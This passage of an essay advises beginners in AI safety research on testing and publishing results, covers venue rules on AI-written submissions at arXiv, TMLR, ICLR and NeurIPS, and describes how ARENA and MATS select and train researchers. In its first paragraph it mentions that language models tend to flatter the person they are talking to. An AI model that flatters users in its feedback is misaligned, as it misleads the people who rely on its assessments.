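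Then the beginner should try to break the result. A commenter on *interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* described studying a small model that predicts text one character at a time, whose weights seemed to show that it had learned the grammar of quotation marks and of brackets. The commenter ran a few test sentences, looked at which characters the model was attending to, and found that both explanations were wrong. In the steering project, the random vector is this kind of test. The beginner can also ask a model for criticism, and Nanda suggests telling it that someone else wrote the work, because models tend to flatter the person they are talking to.

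Nanda starts by assuming that a researcher's own work is false, because research is hard. He is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the past year or two is "substantially false". Beginners have less experience than Nanda, so they should expect some of their own results to be wrong and release their code and data so that others can check them.

If the random vector worked just as well as the happiness vector, the beginner should say so in the title or first sentence. "Steering shows promising but nuanced effects" would hide the only interesting finding. Limitations also belong near the top because, as Nanda points out, readers remember only a few sentences and many stop after the abstract. Here, the beginner should state in the abstract that they tested one small model, used one random vector, and had one model do the ratings.

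Finally, the beginner should be able to defend every sentence. A good test is to read the draft aloud to a friend who may interrupt with "how do you know?", and to cut any claim that has no answer. Nanda accepts using AI for feedback, brainstorming or a rough first draft, but tells people not to have it write the whole thing. A beginner who would refuse to let a draft be published as an example of heavily AI-written work isn't ready to submit it. The workshop chairs asked for this permission from people who had submitted such abstracts, and nearly all of them refused.

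The choice of outlet then depends mostly on how much the result deserves of other people's time.

| Outlet | What it suits | Who has to read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private document | A finished exercise, or a result that the author hasn't yet tried to break | Friends who have agreed to |
| Blog post | A small clear finding, a replication, a negative result or a helpful explanation | Nobody |
| Workshop paper | A new result that has survived real attempts to break it and that specialists would want to know | Volunteer reviewers |
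| Conference paper | A larger result, compared with the standard methods, usually with a co-author who knows the conventions | Volunteer reviewers, who apply a higher standard |

The steering project would normally stay private, but it might become a post if the random vector did surprisingly well and the effect appeared in several models. Even at conferences, acceptance is an unreliable sign of quality. Nanda cites an experiment at NeurIPS in which a second, independent committee would have rejected half of the papers that the first had selected for special recognition.

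### What the venues now require

arXiv holds every listed author responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it. Research Information reported its penalty for "incontrovertible evidence" that authors didn't check AI output, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover remarks. The authors get a one-year ban, and after that a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will take them. The rule catches carelessness more than bad research, since anyone who deletes the chatbot's remarks and checks the references will probably escape it.

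Some of arXiv's other rules affect typical first projects. It may decline course projects, and new authors generally need an endorsement from someone who has already posted several papers. It also bars unpublished review papers in computer science, so a newcomer's literature review is better suited to a blog. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) found that AI-written text was more common in reviews than in other papers. But AI-written papers that weren't reviews outnumbered AI-written reviews by almost six to one, so the rule doesn't affect most AI-written papers.

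Since October 2026 arXiv has also limited each author to two new submissions a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap. arXiv still received a record 42,152 papers that October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the volume of published science depend on how much time moderators have, and notes that rejected submissions count towards the limit. Few beginners will notice it, because someone learning to do research properly won't finish two papers a month.

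TMLR's submission quotas could matter more to people working alone. The journal announced them in June 2026, after single-author submissions had grown thirteenfold in a year. Each researcher has an annual quota, and a paper with more authors uses less of each person's quota. A single-author paper uses half and a nine-author paper uses a ninth, so someone who works alone can submit two papers a year. Active reviewers and editors get twice the quota. For its 2027 conference, ICLR lets new authors submit one paper without a qualified reviewer among the authors, and nobody can submit more than 20. ICLR admits that the reviewer rule tempts people to add an experienced researcher who did none of the work.

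ICLR also publishes all authors' names after review, even for rejected papers. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee suggest that other venues do the same, so that people take more care over what they submit. Publishing names could also scare off the hesitant beginners that the advice to start early is meant to help. They can still practise in private, and they needn't be ashamed of a rejected paper that honestly reports a small result.

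Anyone who uses AI while writing should keep dated drafts. NeurIPS rejected 178 of the 969 papers in its position-paper track under its rule on AI-written text. Another 123 papers got a chance to prove that they had complied, which required a version history showing that the ideas were in the paper before the AI edited it and that a person had checked the result. NeurIPS expects such records to become a normal requirement.

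## How MATS and ARENA use projects to train and select people

A beginner working alone can go months without meeting anyone who would notice that the work is going wrong. ARENA and MATS both give people regular contact with researchers who would notice. ARENA teaches mostly through exercises with known answers and ends with a week-long project, while MATS fellows spend nearly all their time on one piece of research. Both programs turn away most applicants.

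### ARENA's exercises and final project

ARENA runs a five-week course in London, with an optional first week. On most days participants hear a lecture and then work through coding exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants available to help. They start with the basics of neural networks, then spend one week on transformers and interpretability, one on reinforcement learning, and one on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. The exercises include building GPT-2 from scratch and reproducing a well-known study of how a model completes a sentence like "Anna and Ben went to the park, and Ben gave the ball to" with the right name.

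For the final week, ARENA strongly encourages participants to repeat the results of a published paper, or even extend them. One suggestion is to apply the method from the exercise about names to something else the model can do. This is very close to one of Nanda's mini-projects, and ARENA's timetable also fits his limit of about a month on the basics.

ARENA's newest results come from its May and June 2026 course, which received 571 applications, up from about 370 for the January course. ARENA reports 30 offers in one place and 35 in another, so about 5 or 6% of applicants received one. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished. Twelve of them had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight had already worked on AI safety. ARENA says it is not a true entry-level program. It selects people with a form, a coding test and an interview, so applicants don't need a finished project.

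Participants rated their own skills out of 10 at the start and end of the course. They also estimated how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone.

| Week | Skill before | Skill after | Estimated weeks alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network basics | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
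| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

The estimates add up to almost ten weeks for material that took four. But these are impressions, and people who have just enjoyed a course may judge it generously. One participant thought the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed. A beginner who uses ARENA's free curriculum, finds a study partner and sets a deadline may get part of that benefit without a place on the course.

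Some participants found the evaluations exercises less polished and said they gave less immediate feedback on whether the work was on track. Some also wanted to learn what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. A beginner needs similar judgement to think of the random-vector control in the steering project. Exercises with known answers probably teach coding better than they teach this judgement. Several participants wanted more time for the final project.

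It is hard to tell how much the course helps people find work. Six of the 26 had full-time AI safety jobs lined up at the end, but all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, and two of them said this was a direct result of attending. ARENA surveyed people on the last day, so its figures leave out any jobs they found later. The course did seem to help people decide whether the field suited them. Their average confidence that AI safety was right for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10.

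### MATS's projects and mentors

MATS's *Summer 2026* describes its largest program so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps when a project gets stuck.

MATS divides its mentors into streams, each with its own research agenda, and the way fellows get their research questions varies by stream. In one cybersecurity stream, fellows are assigned a direction and choose their own tactics. In a large stream that includes mentors from Anthropic and Redwood Research, dozens of researchers pitch projects, and fellows have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. In a stream on the theory of trustworthy AI, the mentor and fellow aim to agree on a topic by the second week. Most fellows can therefore rely on a mentor's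 judgement about which questions matter, as Nanda recommends, instead of answering Wentworth's Hamming questions alone.

MATS fellows have two milestones, a project proposal or research plan and then a poster at a symposium (MATS, 2026). Reviewers judge both without knowing whose work they are reading. Their verdict and the mentor's endorsement decide who gets a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about three quarters of fellows continue.

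MATS reports more than 630 participating researchers and at least 215 papers. It says 75% of alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

### One applicant in Nanda's stream

Suppose a software engineer with no publications applied to Nanda's stream in August 2025. The engineer chose an interpretability problem, perhaps from Nanda's list of suggestions, and spent about 12 hours on it. The limit was 20 hours, not counting general study beforehand, and Nanda allowed up to two more for a summary. The engineer then sent him a write-up of what they had done and learned.

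In Nanda's ideal application, the applicant teaches him something new. They state a hypothesis, gather evidence for and against it, and explain both clearly. He strongly recommended using AI tools, but said he would reject documents that read like AI slop. MATS's general application, however, bans AI-written text unless a particular test allows it.

About 32 applicants got into a paid, five-week online phase. For the first three weeks, participants studied part time and did mini-projects together. They spent the last two on a full-time research sprint in pairs, which Nanda used to choose about eight people to continue. Those chosen spent 12 weeks in Berkeley from January 2026, writing papers in pairs. Each pair got an hour and a half of Nanda's time a week, so they had to make most decisions themselves. Nanda says the typical fellow publishes at least one paper as joint first author at a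 top machine learning conference.

These steps resemble the stages in Nanda's guide for people working alone, except that here he decides who reaches the next one. About three quarters of the online group don't advance, but in the summer 2025 program, five of them found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers.

*Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced another round with the same structure. About 32 people would work online in February and March 2026, and about eight would continue in person from June to August.

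### Projects, credentials and the odds of getting in

Nanda designed the task so that he could choose promising people with unimpressive résumés. Five of his eight fellows in summer 2025 had little interpretability experience. He lists 33 people from four recent cohorts, including seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two financial traders, but the largest group was nine machine learning doctoral students or recent graduates. A project lets outsiders compete, though people with research training may well produce better projects.

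It also takes time. Someone with a job might fit the 12 hours into a few weekends, but would struggle to take two weeks off for the sprint. Nanda admits that the online phase is hard for busy people and that the competition makes some participants very stressed.

Most of MATS relies less on finished projects. For the winter 2027 program, applicants first filled out a form and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those applying for experimental research then took one or two tests of research taste and coding before applying to individual streams, whose mentors could ask for interviews and further work.

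*My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) describes how one applicant got into an OpenAI stream with no machine learning experience on their CV and a coding score that seemed low. Eight other streams rejected them. The whole process took them 35 to 40 hours, two or three times as long as Nanda's task, and produced research proposals instead of results. They spent more than half of that time writing about 4,500 words of answers. They had written three papers in other fields and were an intern at a well-known technology company, but they thought their essay had won them the interview. In it, they explained which models they would use and how intermediate results would change their plans, which is easier to do after running a few experiments. MATS recommends self-directed projects and public write-ups as preparation, along with courses like ARENA.

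Even so, most applicants don't get in. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, said that the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, when MATS accepted about 7% of those who completed every stage. MATS probably rejects many people who could do useful research. It encourages them to apply again, but a beginner who won't start research without a place may wait for years.

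### Whether project work predicts later performance

Two weeks of research should be better evidence of research ability than a CV, since it is a sample of the work itself. Nanda still calls his assessment of applicants "super noisy". The result of a 12-hour project depends partly on choosing a problem that happens to work out, and a sprint in pairs makes it hard to judge each person's ability.

Nearly all of his fellows have published, but that doesn't settle the matter, because he chose the people with the best sprints and then supervised them. Nobody knows what the other 24 would have done with the same help. A better test would be to score every application, admit a few lower-scoring people by lottery, and have reviewers who don't know the scores compare everyone's later work. MATS doesn't appear to have published anything like this.

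For the same reason, the careers of MATS alumni can't show that starting early works for everyone. Suppose 1,000 people each do a small project and apply, and MATS admits 43. If 75% of those 43 end up working in the field, that is about 32 people, whether the other 957 learned a great deal from their projects or gave up in frustration. Even for the 32, it is hard to separate the effect of the early project from the effects of the mentor, the money and the colleagues. MATS also chooses people who were likely to do well anyway.

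### Whether the programs grow the field too fast

In 2023, critics said that programs like MATS were training more people than the field could employ, helping some of them into work that makes AI more powerful, and diluting the field's thinking with naive or overly deferential newcomers. MATS called these concerns real and important, but replied that its alumni had founded organisations that would hire others, and that most fellows would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway. The last point answers the criticism about making AI more powerful fairly well, but it also makes it harder to credit MATS with its alumni's careers. To discourage deference, MATS had fellows write a plan that named the danger they were addressing and explained how their project would help.

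Kidd returned to dilution in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), writing that he didn't really understand the concern. He argued that if outreach attracts many weak candidates, funders and programs like ARENA and MATS can keep their standards high, and forums can moderate posts. A commenter who had long judged grant applications replied that such filters stop working because people who feel entitled to a place learn what selectors look for and imitate it. Kidd said that MATS had raised its standards with every program for four years and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants.

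Kidd gave the falling acceptance rate as part of his answer. The commenter pointed out that the rate would also fall if more people were trying to game the process, and Kidd later said he hadn't meant the number to settle the question by itself. He added that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved, though he had no charts ready. The commenter suspected that ratings rose because more mentors now wanted only machine learning skill, and Kidd thought that was basically right.

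The commenter's worry is more plausible now that an AI agent can produce a respectable-looking project, as the very large number of submissions to the interpretability workshop suggests. Nanda's sprint offers some protection, much more than a written application does, because a partner sees how each person works for two weeks.

### Experiments without strategy

The same commenter claimed that half of the people finishing MATS couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Kidd said this was incorrect in his experience. But he would bet that the average fellow spends far more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than fellows did three years earlier, which he considered a good thing. MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, with little engagement. He said mentors increasingly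 want people who can carry out research, and that many think people can learn strategy on the job.

Neither of them had measured what fellows know. Someone who polled the summer 2025 fellows found that a significant minority seemed to have preordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's book about AI risk. That suggests some serious interest, but people can understand the argument without buying the book. MATS could easily test the claim by asking each fellow to write a page on why AI might be dangerous and having outsiders grade the answers.

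Fellowships raise much the same question that Nanda and Wentworth disagree about, but add career incentives. One MATS mentor thought most of the projects at a poster session were shallow. The mentor saw that fellows' careers benefit most from results that other people can easily recognise, even if their mentors would prefer them to spend the time thinking. For the next cohort, the mentor chose people who seemed happy to think for the whole period without producing much. An applicant with no coding skills had looked for that kind of mentor and found the search incredibly difficult.

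Another commenter suspected that fellows skip strategy sessions because they are competing for extension funding. Kidd replied that 75% of all fellows in the previous program had received an extension, and someone asked how many had applied. MATS has since said that it accepts roughly 80% of fellows who apply for an extension. If both figures describe similar cohorts, more than nine in ten fellows compete for extensions, and their chances are good.

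Kidd thinks mentors may start to value strategic knowledge more as AI takes over running experiments. MATS already tests research taste, but the autumn 2026 applicant described a test that involved forming hypotheses and choosing follow-ups in a fictional scenario. Someone could do well on that test without knowing what the research is for.

### Computing costs and other careers

The steering project runs on a laptop, but experiments on large models can cost thousands of dollars. For winter 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks. Few individuals could pay for that much computing themselves. Someone whose question requires it can start alone but will eventually need a funder or employer to agree to support the work. ARENA covers travel, housing and food but pays no stipend, so participants go up to five weeks without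 pay from the program.

Fellowships may also draw people into research who would do more good in other roles. Kidd mainly argued in 2025 that researchers in AI safety get more status, and often better pay and access to advisers, than people who found organisations or train others. Someone suited to founding an organisation therefore has good reasons to become a researcher or leave the field. Kidd acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he runs such an organisation. His critic agreed that more people should become founders, but thought they should first write publicly and develop their own view of the problem, or learn from a mentor who had.

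A fellowship that ends in a research poster probably adds to the incentive Kidd describes. MATS introduced a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, which may help. People interested in that work can also start small. Kidd suggests drafting a one-page pitch for an organisation and asking others in the field for feedback, which takes less time than most mini-projects.
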